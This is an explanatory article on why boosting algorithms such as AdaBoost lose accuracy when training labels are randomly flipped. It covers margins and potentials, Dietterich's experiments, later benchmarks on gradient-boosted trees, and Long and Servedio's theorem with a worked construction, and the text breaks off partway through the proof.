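# Random label noise and the failure of boosting algorithms that minimise a convex potential

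## What are boosting, margins and random label noise?

Boosting is a machine learning method for building one accurate classifier out of many inaccurate ones. A classifier is a rule that sorts examples into two classes, such as spam and not spam. A boosting algorithm, or booster, trains a simple rule on labelled examples, puts more weight on the examples that the rule got wrong, and trains another simple rule on the reweighted examples. It repeats this for tens or even thousands of rounds, then combines the simple rules by a vote.

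This process depends on the labels being correct. An example that many rules get wrong may be a hard one, in which case the extra weight is useful. But it may also be an easy example with the wrong label, and the extra weight then pushes the booster to fit the error. In *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, Long and Servedio (2010) proved that even rare and purely random label errors can make a large family of boosters fail. Understanding their result and the debate over what it means requires a few definitions.

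### Weak learners and what boosting promises

Boosting came out of the theoretical question of whether an algorithm that does only slightly better than guessing could be turned into one that is as accurate as you like. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant posed this question, as Schapire (1999) recounts in *A Brief Introduction to Boosting*.

Each training example is a pair (x, y), where x is the description of the example and the label y is +1 or −1. A base classifier h is a simple rule that assigns +1 or −1 to every x, for instance by checking whether a certain word occurs in an email. A weak learner is a procedure that, for any distribution of examples, returns a base classifier with an error of at most ½ − γ, where γ > 0 is its advantage over random guessing. *Optimal Weak to Strong Learning* (2022) gives a modern version of the definition, in which the weak learner needs only some fixed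 number of examples and some fixed probability of success. A strong learner can bring the error as close to zero as desired, given enough data.

The phrase "whatever distribution" is the most important part of that definition, because it means a booster can reweight the examples and still count on getting a useful hypothesis back.

Schapire showed that the answer to Kearns and Valiant's question is yes, and a year later Yoav Freund found a much more efficient construction. These early boosters required the user to know γ in advance. In 1995, Freund and Schapire introduced AdaBoost (short for "adaptive boosting"), which removed that requirement. Most of the later work on noise starts from AdaBoost.

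### AdaBoost, step by step

Take m training examples and give each of them the weight 1/m. Then, in every round:

1. Pass the weighted examples to the weak learner and receive a base classifier h. (If the weak learner cannot handle weights, draw a sample of the examples according to the weights and train on that.)
2. Compute the weighted error ε of h, which is the total weight of the examples that h gets wrong.
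3. Give h the voting weight α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε).
4. Multiply the weight of each example that h got wrong by e^α and the weight of each example that h got right by e^(−α). Rescale so that the weights again add up to 1.

After T rounds, the final classifier predicts the sign of α₁h₁(x) + … + α_T h_T(x).

The formula in step 3 gives a base classifier a vote of 0 if its error is 50%, 0.42 if its error is 30%, and 1.10 if its error is 10%.

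Suppose there are ten examples and the first base classifier gets three of them wrong. Then ε = 0.3 and α = 0.42. After the reweighting, each of the three missed examples has a weight of 1/6 and each of the other seven has a weight of 1/14, so the three together carry half of the total. In every round, the missed examples end up with half of the weight, so the base classifier that AdaBoost has just added is no better than random guessing on the new weights, and the weak learner has to find a different one.

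### Score and margin

The score of x, written F(x), is the weighted sum α₁h₁(x) + … + α_T h_T(x), whose sign is the predicted label. The margin of a labelled example is the label times the score, yF(x). It is positive when the vote agrees with the label and negative when it disagrees, and its size reflects how lopsided the vote was. The margin depends on the label in the training set, so if that label is wrong, a confident and correct vote produces a large negative margin.

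Doubling all the voting weights doubles every margin without changing any predictions. Dividing the margin by the sum of the absolute voting weights, |α₁| + … + |α_T|, removes this arbitrary scale and gives the normalised margin, which always lies between −1 and 1. Schapire interprets its size as a measure of confidence, and he used it to explain why, on clean data, AdaBoost's error on new examples often keeps falling after its error on the training examples has reached zero. In an experiment on recognising letters, the margins of the training examples kept growing during those later rounds.

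Long and Servedio use the normalised margin to say how easy a data set is. A set of base classifiers is boostable with margin γ if some weighted vote over them gives every example a normalised margin of at least γ. (They also allow base classifiers that output any number between −1 and 1, with the size standing for confidence.)

The letter γ now stands for both the margin and the weak learner's advantage. The two are nearly the same quantity, and a small value of either means a hard problem. Suppose some vote has a normalised margin of γ on every example. Then its average margin is at least γ under any weighting of the examples. Since the vote is an average over base classifiers, at least one of them (or its opposite) must have a weighted correlation with the labels of at least γ. A correlation of γ corresponds to an error of ½ − γ/2, so a margin of γ guarantees an advantage of γ/2 in every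 round. The minimax theorem from game theory gives the converse.

### Why AdaBoost is a descent on a potential

The four steps implicitly minimise an objective, although they don't state it, and the whole debate about noise depends on that objective. *The Rate of Convergence of AdaBoost* (Mukherjee, Rudin and Schapire, 2013) sets out the derivation.

In each round, AdaBoost multiplies the weight of an example by e^(−α·y·h(x)), where y·h(x) is +1 when h is right and −1 when h is wrong. Over several rounds these factors multiply, so their exponents add up to minus the margin. Apart from the rescaling, the weight of an example is therefore e^(−margin).

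Now consider the total of e^(−margin) over all the training examples, as a function of the voting weights. If you raise the voting weight of a base classifier h slightly, the total changes at a rate of

−Σ yᵢ h(xᵢ) e^(−marginᵢ).

This is the negative of the correlation between h and the labels, computed with AdaBoost's example weights. The total therefore falls fastest along the base classifier with the lowest weighted error, which is the one a good weak learner returns in step 1.

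Moving the voting weight by α multiplies the total by (1 − ε)e^(−α) + εe^α. To minimise this factor, we set its derivative to zero, which gives (1 − ε)e^(−α) = εe^α and so α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε), the formula in step 3. AdaBoost is therefore coordinatewise descent on the sum of e^(−margin). Each round picks the voting weight along which the slope is steepest and moves it to the lowest point in that direction.

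The same calculation bounds the vote's training error. With the best α, each round multiplies the total by 2√(ε(1 − ε)), which is at most e^(−2γ²) if the error ε is at most ½ − γ. Every misclassified example contributes at least 1 to the total, so after T rounds the vote misclassifies at most a fraction e^(−2γ²T) of the training examples. With 1,000 examples and an advantage γ of 0.1, this bound drops below one in a thousand after 346 rounds, so no training errors can remain.

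### Other potentials

AdaBoost's potential function is e^(−z), where z is the margin. Other boosters use a different function φ and otherwise work in much the same way. Freund (2009), in *A more robust boosting algorithm*, gives the general rule that an example's weight is the negative of the potential's slope at its margin, −φ′(z). This follows from the chain rule of calculus. The potential is the penalty for a margin, so the weight is the rate at which the total penalty falls as that margin rises.

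Two alternatives to AdaBoost come up again and again. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani derived LogitBoost from logistic regression, and Domingo and Watanabe designed MadaBoost.

| Booster | Potential φ(z) | Example weight −φ′(z) | Weight at margin −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | e^(−z) | e^(−z) | 148 |
| LogitBoost | ln(1 + e^(−z)) | 1/(1 + e^z) | 0.99 |
| MadaBoost | 1 − z if z ≤ 0; e^(−z) if z > 0 | 1 if z ≤ 0; e^(−z) if z > 0 | 1 |

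The three give almost identical weights to examples that the vote classifies correctly by a wide margin. On examples that the vote gets wrong, AdaBoost's weights grow exponentially, while the other two never give a weight above 1. One might expect this cap to protect a booster against wrong labels, and finding out how far it does so takes experiment as well as proof.

All three potentials are convex. Long and Servedio call φ a convex potential function if it is convex, never increases with the margin, and approaches zero as the margin grows, and if its slope is continuous and negative at zero. A convex potential booster adjusts the voting weights to lower the total of such a φ. Because φ is convex, pushing an example further onto the wrong side can never reduce that example's weight. Convexity also lets a computer minimise the total efficiently, since any local minimum of a convex function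 is also a global minimum.

### Three ways for labels to be wrong

The simplest model of bad labels is random classification noise, which Dana Angluin and Philip Laird proposed in 1988. The noise flips each example's true label with probability η, independently of everything else. The noise rate η is the same for every example and lies below one half (at one half the labels would carry no information).

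Under Massart noise, each example x has its own flip probability η(x), and the model requires only that no η(x) exceed some bound below one half. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, motivates this by pointing out that human experts find some cases harder to label than others.

A systematic error depends on the example and recurs whenever someone labels an example of that kind. Diochnos mentions a case from semi-supervised learning, in which an earlier classifier supplies the labels for a later one. The earlier classifier may be wrong more than half of the time on some parts of the data.

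If each example were labelled many times, with independent noise each time, the majority label would eventually be right on every example under random or Massart noise, but systematic error would keep it wrong however many labels were collected.

In the harsher malicious noise model, each example has a fixed probability of falling under the control of an adversary, who may then replace both its description and its label. Kearns and Li showed that once the adversary controls about 4.8% of the examples, for example, no learning algorithm can guarantee an error below 5%. Random classification noise is about as benign as noise gets, which makes a negative result about it striking.

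### Clean error and noisy error

When labels can be wrong, a classifier has two kinds of error. Its clean error is the share of its predictions that disagree with the true labels, which is what people usually care about. Its noisy error is the share that disagree with the corrupted labels, which is normally all that anyone can measure.

Under random classification noise a simple formula connects them. A prediction can disagree with the corrupted label in two ways. Either the prediction is wrong and the label survived, which has probability (1 − η) × clean error, or the prediction is right and the label flipped, which has probability η × (1 − clean error). Adding the two gives

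noisy error = η + (1 − 2η) × clean error.

With η = 0.1, a perfect classifier has a noisy error of 10%, a classifier with a clean error of 5% has a noisy error of 14%, and a coin toss stays at 50%.

Since 1 − 2η is positive, a classifier with lower clean error also has lower noisy error, so the noise doesn't change the ranking of classifiers. A rule that is perfect on clean data is still the best rule after the flips, and its noisy error is exactly η. Diochnos points out that the ranking stays the same even if no perfect rule exists. The noise shrinks the differences in error between classifiers by the factor 1 − 2η, so it takes more data to tell them apart. In the standard bound for a finite set of candidate rules, the sufficient number of examples grows with 1/(1 − 2η)². Compared with noise-free data, that is about 1.6 times as many examples at a noise rate of 10% and 25 times as many at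 40%.

With enough data, random flips would do little harm if we could pick the weighted vote that disagrees with the fewest labels. But finding that vote is NP-hard when no vote fits all the labels, as is usual after random flips. Freund notes this, and finding a vote with at most twice as many disagreements is also NP-hard. Boosters minimise a potential instead because they can do so quickly.

The formula above holds for counts of errors but not for potentials. If the vote classifies an example correctly with a score of size 5 and η is 0.1, the expected penalty under AdaBoost's potential is 0.9·e^(−5) + 0.1·e^5, or about 14.8, while a score of zero would give a penalty of only 1. This does no harm on a single example, because the score with the lowest expected penalty is about 1.1 and still has the right sign. But a booster has to find one set of voting weights for all the examples, and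 shrinking the score on one can make it misclassify another.

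## What happens to AdaBoost when training labels are wrong?

A mislabelled example gains weight round after round in AdaBoost, because base classifiers that have learned the real pattern in the data predict a different label from the one given.

An example's weight grows fast if the base classifiers keep getting it wrong. Suppose that every base classifier has a weighted error of 0.3, and therefore a voting weight of 0.42. In each round, AdaBoost multiplies an example's weight by 1.53 if the new base classifier gets the example wrong and by 0.65 otherwise, then rescales all the weights by the same factor. Since 1.53 is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, times 0.65, after ten rounds an example that every base classifier got wrong weighs (0.7/0.3)^10, or about 4,800, times as much as one that every base classifier got right.

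Hard examples with correct labels usually gain much less weight, because some of the base classifiers get them right. An example that three of the ten base classifiers missed weighs only 13 times as much as one that none of them missed, while the example that all ten missed weighs almost 380 times as much as the one that three missed. The heaviest examples in a noisy data set therefore tend to be the mislabelled ones.

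### How base classifiers come to fit the flipped labels

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 training examples have flipped labels and that the weak learner's first rule predicts every true label correctly. The rule disagrees with the 100 flipped labels, so its measured error is 0.1 and its voting weight is 1.10. AdaBoost then reweights the examples so that those 100 hold half of the total weight. Each flipped example now has a weight of 1/200 and each of the other 900 has 1/1,800, so a flipped example counts nine times as much as a correctly labelled one.

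As after every round, the weak learner must now return a different classifier. Suppose the base classifiers are decision trees, which sort examples using a series of tests. The next tree can isolate a small region around a flipped example and predict the wrong label there. This lowers the tree's weighted error even if it misclassifies eight correctly labelled neighbours.

These trees also vote in the final classifier. A tree with a weighted error of 0.4 gets a vote of 0.20, so it takes six of them, all making the same mistake on a new example, to overturn the perfect rule's vote of 1.10. The damage builds up over the rounds. It is a form of overfitting, rather than a failure to fit even the correct labels. Freund later designed a boosting algorithm called BrownBoost that stops trying to fit examples that stay misclassified for too long.

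### Dietterich's experiment

The classic test of this problem on natural data is Dietterich's *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees* (2000). All three methods built an ensemble, which is a set of classifiers that vote, from trees grown by Ross Quinlan's program C4.5.

The first method was bagging (short for "bootstrap aggregation"), which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996. From a training set of m examples, bagging draws m at random with replacement, so some examples appear several times and others not at all. It grows a tree on that sample, repeats this with a fresh sample for each tree, and combines the trees' predictions by vote. The second method, randomised C4.5, uses the full training set for every tree. At each branching, it finds the 20 best tests for splitting the examples and picks one at random. The third was AdaBoost.M1, a version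 of AdaBoost that can handle more than two classes.

Dietterich tested bagging, randomisation and boosting on 33 data sets from the UCI repository, a public collection of machine learning problems. He used 200 trees each for bagging and randomisation, and up to 100 for boosting.

Boosting did best on the original data. It beat a single C4.5 tree by a statistically significant margin on 17 of the 33 data sets and never lost to one. Randomisation beat the single tree on 14 data sets, and bagging beat it on 11. Boosting beat bagging on eight data sets, lost on one and tied on the other 24. On a letter recognition task, the error was 12.3% for a single tree, 5.5% for bagging and 2.7% for boosting.

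He then replaced exactly 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels in nine of the data sets with wrong labels chosen at random. The table shows on how many of the nine the first-named method won, lost and tied.

| Comparison | No added noise | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosting v. single tree | 6–0–3 | 3–3–3 | 2–3–4 | 3–6–0 |
| Boosting v. bagging | 5–0–4 | 1–5–3 | 1–6–2 | 0–6–3 |
| Boosting v. randomisation | 6–1–2 | 2–3–4 | 1–5–3 | 0–5–4 |
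| Bagging v. single tree | 4–0–5 | 6–0–3 | 5–0–4 | 7–0–2 |
| Bagging v. randomisation | 3–3–3 | 5–1–3 | 6–1–2 | 2–0–7 |

Boosting beat bagging without label noise but did clearly worse than bagging when 5% of the labels were wrong. With 20% wrong, boosting did worse than a single tree on six of the nine data sets after 100 extra rounds of training, and better on the other three.

Others had seen signs of this before. Quinlan reported in a 1996 talk that boosted C4.5 did badly on noisy data. Ali and Pazzani found in the same year that randomisation worked less well than bagging in noisy domains, but they used ensembles of only 11 trees. Dietterich conjectured that larger ensembles might overcome the noise, but they did not do so for boosting. He also cites Freund and Schapire (1996), who introduced the AdaBoost variant, and Maclin and Opitz (1997) and Bauer and Kohavi (1999), who showed that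 ensembles can significantly improve accuracy.

Dietterich picked the nine data sets because at least two of the methods had differed significantly on them, so they aren't a random sample. He warns that his significance test finds differences too often, which makes the ties more trustworthy than the wins. The win counts also don't measure how large the losses were.

He also corrupted the labels before splitting the data into training and test sets, so the test labels contained errors too, and he measured error against those noisy labels. Random flips only shrink the measured gaps between classifiers (to 60% of their size at a noise rate of 20% with two classes), so this would, if anything, have hidden some of boosting's losses.

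### What the noise did to the individual trees

An ensemble benefits from trees that are accurate and also from trees that make different mistakes, since a vote can correct a mistake only if most of the trees don't share it. Dietterich measured both properties for every pair of trees. For the second he used a statistic called κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

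The correction for chance matters when one class is common. If two trees each put 90% of the examples in the same class, they will agree on 82% of the examples by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, their κ is only 0.44. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means the trees disagree systematically.

On the "sick" data set without added noise, the bagged trees were accurate but very similar to each other. The boosted trees varied widely in both accuracy and agreement, and boosting had the lowest error of the three methods. After Dietterich corrupted 20% of the labels, the boosted trees had an error of about 45% and a κ close to zero, so most of them were little better than random guesses. The randomised trees' error rose by about 20 percentage points, as expected from the noise in the test labels, and they were no more diverse than before.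 The bagged trees became noticeably more diverse. Dietterich found the same general pattern in most of the data sets.

Dietterich also checked directly whether the weights caused the problem. The "sick" training set had 560 corrupted examples and 2,240 intact ones. The corrupted examples' share of the total weight rose quickly from 20% and settled at about 50%.

The earlier example with the perfect rule suggests why the share of the weight on corrupted examples settles at about one half. That share is the weighted error of any rule that matches the true labels. While it is below one half, AdaBoost can still use such a rule, and adding the rule to the vote raises the share to one half. If the share goes higher, the weak learner can do better by fitting the corrupted labels, which takes weight off those examples again. At one half, the weights contain almost no information about the true labels,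 so we would expect the trees to look like guesses.

### Why bagging suffers less

Bagging does not reweight examples, so a mislabelled example appears on average once in each tree's sample, however many trees came before. If 20% of the labels are wrong, about 20% of each tree's training data are mislabelled, compared with half of the training weight in AdaBoost.

Dietterich suggests a second reason, which also explains the increase in diversity. Each draw misses a given example with probability 1 − 1/m, so all m draws miss it with probability (1 − 1/m)^m, which is about 36.8% for large m. The training set for each tree therefore leaves out more than a third of the mislabelled examples, and a different set of them each time. A wrong label can make C4.5 split off a region around it, but that region will be missing from many of the trees and have different borders in others, so the vote can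 reduce some of the damage.

Randomised C4.5 trains each tree on every example, including all the mislabelled ones. This fits the results, in which bagging beat randomisation on five of the nine data sets at 5% noise and on six at 10%. But Dietterich calls his explanation of bagging a hypothesis and says it is harder to verify than the one about AdaBoost's weights.

Label noise still makes bagged trees less accurate, but it increases their advantage over a single tree, because voting can correct mistakes made by individual trees.

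### How much accuracy does AdaBoost lose?

Mazuelas and Álvarez (2025), in *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees*, report the sizes of the losses, which a count of wins leaves out. They flipped 10% or 20% of the training labels at random and measured AdaBoost's error on eight small data sets (540 to 1,055 examples each) and three taken from much larger collections. For each of the eight, they averaged the error over 100 random splits into training and test data.

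| Data set | Error with clean labels | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 20% | 22% | 25% |
| German credit | 24% | 30% | 34% |
| Blood transfusion | 24% | 27% | 30% |
| Credit | 14% | 18% | 24% |
| Diabetes | 27% | 31% | 34% |
| Raisin | 15% | 19% | 24% |
| QSAR | 14% | 19% | 24% |
| Climate | 8.5% | 12% | 20% |
| Susy | 24% | 24% | 26% |
| Higgs | 33% | 35% | 37% |
| Forest cover | 20% | 22% | 24% |

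On the eight small data sets, the error rose by an average of 3.9 percentage points at 10% noise and 8.8 points at 20%. On Climate, it more than doubled. On the last three data sets, it rose by only two to four points even at 20%. Their larger size may be part of the reason, but they also differ from the others in other ways.

AdaBoost loses a good deal of accuracy on natural data when labels are noisy, but it still does much better than chance. With clean labels, it had the best average rank of the nine boosters in the study, which is a reason to use it where labels are reliable. RMBoost, the paper's proposed method, ranked second on clean labels and lost less than half as much accuracy as AdaBoost to random label noise.

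Which labels are wrong can affect AdaBoost as much as how many are wrong. Mazuelas and Álvarez also tested non-random flips by training a reference booster on the clean labels and then flipping the labels of the examples it classified most confidently. Flipping 10% of the labels this way raised AdaBoost's error by 8.1 points, almost as much as flipping 20% at random.

### Gradient-boosted trees

Most current applications of boosting to tabular data use gradient-boosted decision trees, through software such as XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. Gradient boosting computes how steeply each example's penalty changes with its score and fits the next tree to those slopes. A badly misclassified example has a steep slope, so it has more influence on the next tree, much as a heavily weighted example does in AdaBoost.

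For two classes, XGBoost's standard loss is the same potential that LogitBoost uses, which caps the influence of any single example. Mislabelled examples can still come to dominate training as the model gets the others right, but more slowly than in AdaBoost.

Eisenbürger, Otten and colleagues (2024) measured how slowly this happens in *Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise*. They trained XGBoost with up to 60% of the training labels wrong and tested it against clean labels. On Covertype, a forest-cover data set, the slopes of mislabelled examples averaged about 1.5 times those of correctly labelled ones by the tenth round. The factor of 4,800 above is only loosely comparable because it compares two extreme examples, but the difference suggests how much milder the effect can be.

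They also tracked XGBoost's predictions on mislabelled training examples in a data set about dry beans, where 10% of the labels were wrong. At first, XGBoost mostly predicted the true label despite being trained on the wrong one. With further training it gradually switched, and after about 95 rounds it predicted the wrong label as often as the true one. This took about 60 rounds when all the mislabelled examples in a class had the same wrong label.

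Eisenbürger and colleagues conclude that gradient-boosted trees are naturally robust to label noise, especially early in training. This is the best evidence that the early findings about AdaBoost don't fully apply to these models, and it suggests that robustness depends heavily on when training stops. With 30% of the labels wrong and training stopped early, XGBoost reached an accuracy of 85.9% on Adult (a data set about incomes), 90.4% on Breast Cancer and 76.9% on Covertype. The models were still useful at these accuracies, but the figures come from single runs, and the paper doesn't compare them with results on clean labels to show how much the noise reduced accuracy.

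Other recent comparisons are less favourable. Su, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ITBoost*, ran AdaBoost, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost with default settings on a data set called Jasmine and found that performance fell consistently as they added noise. However, *ITBoost* presents a rival method, which reaches 91.8% accuracy on the clean version of Jasmine, while none of its seven competitors gets above 83.2%. That is a surprisingly large gain from changing how much each example counts, and the comparison needs replication before readers rely on it much.

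*TabICLv2* (2026) introduces a neural network pretrained for tabular data and tests it on six two-class data sets with little noise of their own. As the share of training labels replaced by random ones rose from 0% to 50%, tree-based methods, including CatBoost, tended to lose more performance than the network did. CatBoost had the benefit of early stopping and averaging over several models. With two classes, a random label is right about half the time, so replacing 50% of the labels makes only about 25% of them wrong.

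Both papers plot the decline of the standard boosters as curves without giving exact numbers. Mazuelas and Álvarez give exact error increases for only one XGBoost variant, which uses a quadratic penalty instead of the usual one. Its error rose by just 1.7 percentage points at 10% noise and 2.8 points at 20%, but it started from 22% on the Credit data, where AdaBoost started from 14%. These small increases can't be used to estimate how much label noise affects XGBoost as people normally run it.

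Implementation details may matter as much as the choice between boosting and bagging. In *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, Bhargava and Stamp (2025) trained ten kinds of model to sort 8,054 malware samples into seven families, with between 10% and 100% of the labels flipped. A plain gradient boosting machine was robust to the flipped labels, while XGBoost and LightGBM, which use the same basic method and had similar accuracy on clean labels, were not. Bhargava and Stamp don't identify the cause, but differences in settings such as tree depth are a plausible explanation, since deeper trees can more easily isolate single examples.

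The same study found that random forest was the least robust of the ten. Random forest is a close relative of bagging that also limits which features each split may use, so Dietterich's results suggest it should do well. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) found that it lost only 0.75 points of accuracy on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, with 20% of the labels flipped. Bhargava and Stamp describe their procedure inconsistently, mentioning flipped test labels in one place and flipped training labels in others, which weakens their ranking as evidence. Still, Dietterich's ordering of bagging above boosting under noise is a strong tendency in one set of experiments with C4.5 trees, and it may not hold for every pair of modern implementations.

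## Why can random noise defeat any booster that minimises a convex potential?

In the experiments with decision trees, boosting lost accuracy because the trees were flexible enough to fit the wrong labels. This suggests using base classifiers that are too simple to isolate a single example, or using a potential that caps the weights, as LogitBoost and MadaBoost do.

Long and Servedio proved that both remedies together can still fail. In their construction the booster has only two base classifiers and works with the exact noisy distribution instead of a sample from it, so it can't overfit. It still misclassifies half of the examples it trains on, even though a different vote over the same two base classifiers gets all of them right.

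### The theorem

The theorem covers every convex potential function φ as defined earlier, including the potentials of AdaBoost, LogitBoost and MadaBoost. *The perils of being unhinged* (Long and Servedio, 2021) lists two well-known functions that don't qualify. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z), which support vector machines use, has a kink at z = 1, so its slope isn't continuous. The straight line 1 − z falls below zero instead of levelling off at zero. The squared loss (1 − z)² is also convex, but it doesn't qualify because it rises again once the margin exceeds 1.

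Long and Servedio define noise tolerance using data sets that some weighted vote over the base classifiers classifies perfectly before the labels are randomly flipped at rate η. A booster tolerates random classification noise at rate η if, for every such data set and every ε > 0, it at some stage produces a classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − η − ε. At a noise rate of 10%, for example, the booster has to get arbitrarily close to 90% clean accuracy.

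They ask for an accuracy of 1 − η instead of 100% because Adam Kalai and Servedio had shown that no booster can guarantee higher accuracy if it treats its weak learner as a black box. Some boosters that build branching programs (classifiers that route each example through a graph of base classifiers) do reach 1 − η.

The theorem uses examples that are points x = (x₁, x₂) in a square, with both coordinates between −1 and 1. The two base classifiers simply output the coordinates, so h₁(x) = x₁ and h₂(x) = x₂. For every convex potential φ and every noise rate η between 0 and ½, there are a number γ > 0 and a set of four examples such that:

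- some weighted vote over h₁ and h₂ classifies all four examples correctly, with a normalised margin of at least γ;
- the weighted vote that minimises the total of φ under random flips at rate η misclassifies two of the four.

An accuracy of 50% is below 1 − η for every noise rate η under one half, so no booster that finds this minimum tolerates random noise at any of these rates. The noise is represented by exact proportions, so at η = 0.1 each example counts as nine parts correctly labelled and one part mislabelled. Collecting more data therefore wouldn't help.

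For each potential φ and noise rate η, the theorem gives a data set that defeats the booster. That data set can depend on both φ and η, so the theorem doesn't show that a single data set defeats every potential. It also doesn't imply that noise ruins boosting on most data sets.

Summaries often obscure the order of the quantifiers. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) describes the result as a single data distribution on which any convex potential fails at any nonzero noise rate. Long and Servedio's informal summary from 2021 is similar, although the formal statement in the same paper has the quantifiers in the right order.

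Van Rooyen and colleagues point out that the result applies beyond boosting to any method that minimises a convex potential over linear scores, including ordinary logistic regression.

In 2008, Long and Servedio proved the theorem for a booster that adjusts one voting weight at a time. Their 2010 version treats the exact minimiser separately and extends the result to boosters that stop early or limit the size of their votes.

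### Four easy examples

All four examples have the true label +1, and two of them are identical.

| Example | Position | Copies | Score with voting weights α₁ and α₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-margin example | (1, 0) | 1 | α₁ |
| Penalizer | (γ, −γ) | 2 | γ(α₁ − α₂) |
| Puller | (γ, 5γ) | 1 | γ(α₁ + 5α₂) |

Every first coordinate is positive, so h₁ alone classifies all four examples correctly, with a margin of 1 on the large-margin example and γ on the other three. A vote that gives h₂ more weight than h₁ misclassifies both penalizers.

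The construction doesn't depend on all the labels being positive. This matters because a constant classifier that always answers +1 would be perfect on positive examples alone, and although it isn't among the base classifiers, one could easily add it. A positive example at x has the same margin under every vote over h₁ and h₂ as a negative example at −x, so we can move half of each example's weight to its mirror image without changing the potential of any such vote. A constant answer is then right only half of the time, and by symmetry, adding a constant classifier doesn't lower the minimum potential.

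Noise gives every example an ideal score, at which its expected penalty is lowest. An example with score s has an expected penalty of (1 − η)φ(s) + ηφ(−s). For AdaBoost's potential at η = 0.1, the ideal score is about 1.1.

Without the large-margin example and with γ = 0.07, the booster can give the penalizers and the puller their ideal score of 1.1 by setting α₁ to about 15.7 and α₂ to 0. This vote is right on all three and would also be right on the large-margin example. But the large-margin example would then have a score of about 15.7, and in the one case in ten where its label is wrong, AdaBoost's penalty would be about e^15.7, or more than six million.

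So putting the large-margin example back forces α₁ down to between 1 and 2. The scores that h₁ gives the other three examples shrink to about 0.1, far below their ideal, and the booster can improve on them only by using h₂.

A positive weight on h₂ increases the puller's margin and decreases the penalizers' margins. The puller's second coordinate is 5γ and each of the two penalizers' is −γ, so the puller's gain initially outweighs their combined loss by five to two. The booster therefore raises α₂. If γ is small enough, it continues until α₂ exceeds α₁ and both penalizers are misclassified.

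Freund gives the same intuition for linear classifiers in general. If a perfect vote gives some examples large margins, flipping their labels makes those margins negative, and a booster can lower the total penalty by moving away from that vote.

### AdaBoost's potential at 10% noise

For φ(z) = e^(−z) and η = 0.1, Long and Servedio's proof gives γ ≈ 0.0696. We can follow a booster that starts with every voting weight at zero and adjusts one weight at a time.

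In the first round, the total penalty falls fastest along h₁. The booster sets α₁ to 1.34, which puts all four examples on the correct side. Changing α₁ further would not lower the penalty, so in the second round the booster sets α₂, the weight on h₂, to 1.41. This lowers the total penalty but gives the penalizers a score of about −0.005, so the classifier, which was perfect after one round, now misclassifies them. Later rounds make only small adjustments, and the weights settle at α₁ ≈ 1.321 and α₂ ≈ 1.413.

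| Example | Score after round 1 | Expected penalty | Score at the minimum | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-margin example | 1.343 | 0.62 | 1.321 | 0.61 |
| Each penalizer | 0.093 | 0.93 | −0.006 | 1.01 |
| Puller | 0.093 | 0.93 | 0.584 | 0.68 |
| Total of all four | | 3.41 | | 3.31 |

The puller's expected penalty falls by 0.25, while the two penalizers' penalties rise by a total of 0.15, so the change lowers the potential. But it makes accuracy much worse, because the puller was already classified correctly and both penalizers are now misclassified.

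Stopping after one round would have prevented this booster's failure, but Long and Servedio found a way to rotate the examples so that even the first round ends at the bad minimum.

The failure does not depend on a finely tuned γ, even though a penalizer score of −0.006 is tiny. The table gives the minimum for several values of γ with the same potential and noise rate.

| γ | α₁ | α₂ | Penalizer score | Clean accuracy |
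|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.40 | 0.95 | +0.045 | 100% |
| 0.0696 | 1.32 | 1.41 | −0.006 | 50% |
| 0.05 | 1.27 | 2.01 | −0.037 | 50% |
| 0.02 | 1.17 | 5.16 | −0.080 | 50% |

Every γ below about 0.0736 produces the failure. At that threshold, the penalizers' score is zero, so α₁ and α₂ are equal. Balancing the puller against the penalizers then requires a puller score of ln 1.8, or 0.588. With equal weights the puller's score is 6γα₁, so α₁ must be 0.098/γ. At γ = 0.05 this would be 1.96, far more than the flipped copy of the large-margin example allows. The minimum therefore has a smaller α₁, and the penalizers score below zero.

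Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022) found the same pattern experimentally in *What killed the Convex Booster?*. They trained their own booster on this construction with four losses, varying γ and the noise rate. Below some threshold value of γ, the weighted votes it learned were no more accurate than random guessing on the clean examples. A higher noise rate tended to raise the threshold.

The same calculation for AdaBoost's potential gives a threshold of about 0.034 at a noise rate of 0.1%, 0.050 at 1%, 0.074 at 10% and 0.083 at 40%. A booster that minimises this potential therefore fails on a data set with γ = 0.03 at all four noise rates, but on one with γ = 0.06 it fails at 10% and not at 1%. The data set in the theorem has to be chosen after the noise rate because a small enough γ makes the booster fail at any given nonzero noise rate, but no single γ does so at every rate.

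### The proof for any convex potential

The general proof follows the same lines, but it can't use a formula for φ. It works with the slope of an example's expected penalty as its score s changes:

Z(s) = (1 − η)φ′(s) − ηφ′(−s).

(Long and Servedio's Z is this quantity divided by η, which doesn't affect the argument.) A negative Z(s) means raising the score would lower the expected penalty.

The proof needs only a few facts about Z. It is continuous and never decreases, because φ is convex and its slope is continuous. At zero it equals (1 − 2η)φ′(0), which is negative. For large s it is positive, because φ′(s) tends to zero while −ηφ′(−s) is at least −ηφ′(0), which is positive. Raising the score therefore lowers the potential at first, but eventually raises it because of the flipped copies.

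Call the penalizers' score p = γ(α₁ − α₂) and the puller's score q = γ(α₁ + 5α₂). At a minimum, the total penalty has zero slope in both voting weights. For α₂ this means

5Z(q) = 2Z(p),

and for α₁ it means

Z(α₁) + 2γZ(p) + γZ(q) = 0.

Using the first equation to replace 2Z(p) in the second gives Z(α₁) = −6γZ(q).

Long and Servedio look for a solution in which α₁ is positive and α₂ = (1 + γ)α₁. Any such solution misclassifies both penalizers, because it gives them a score of −γ²α₁, which is negative. It remains to show that such a solution exists.

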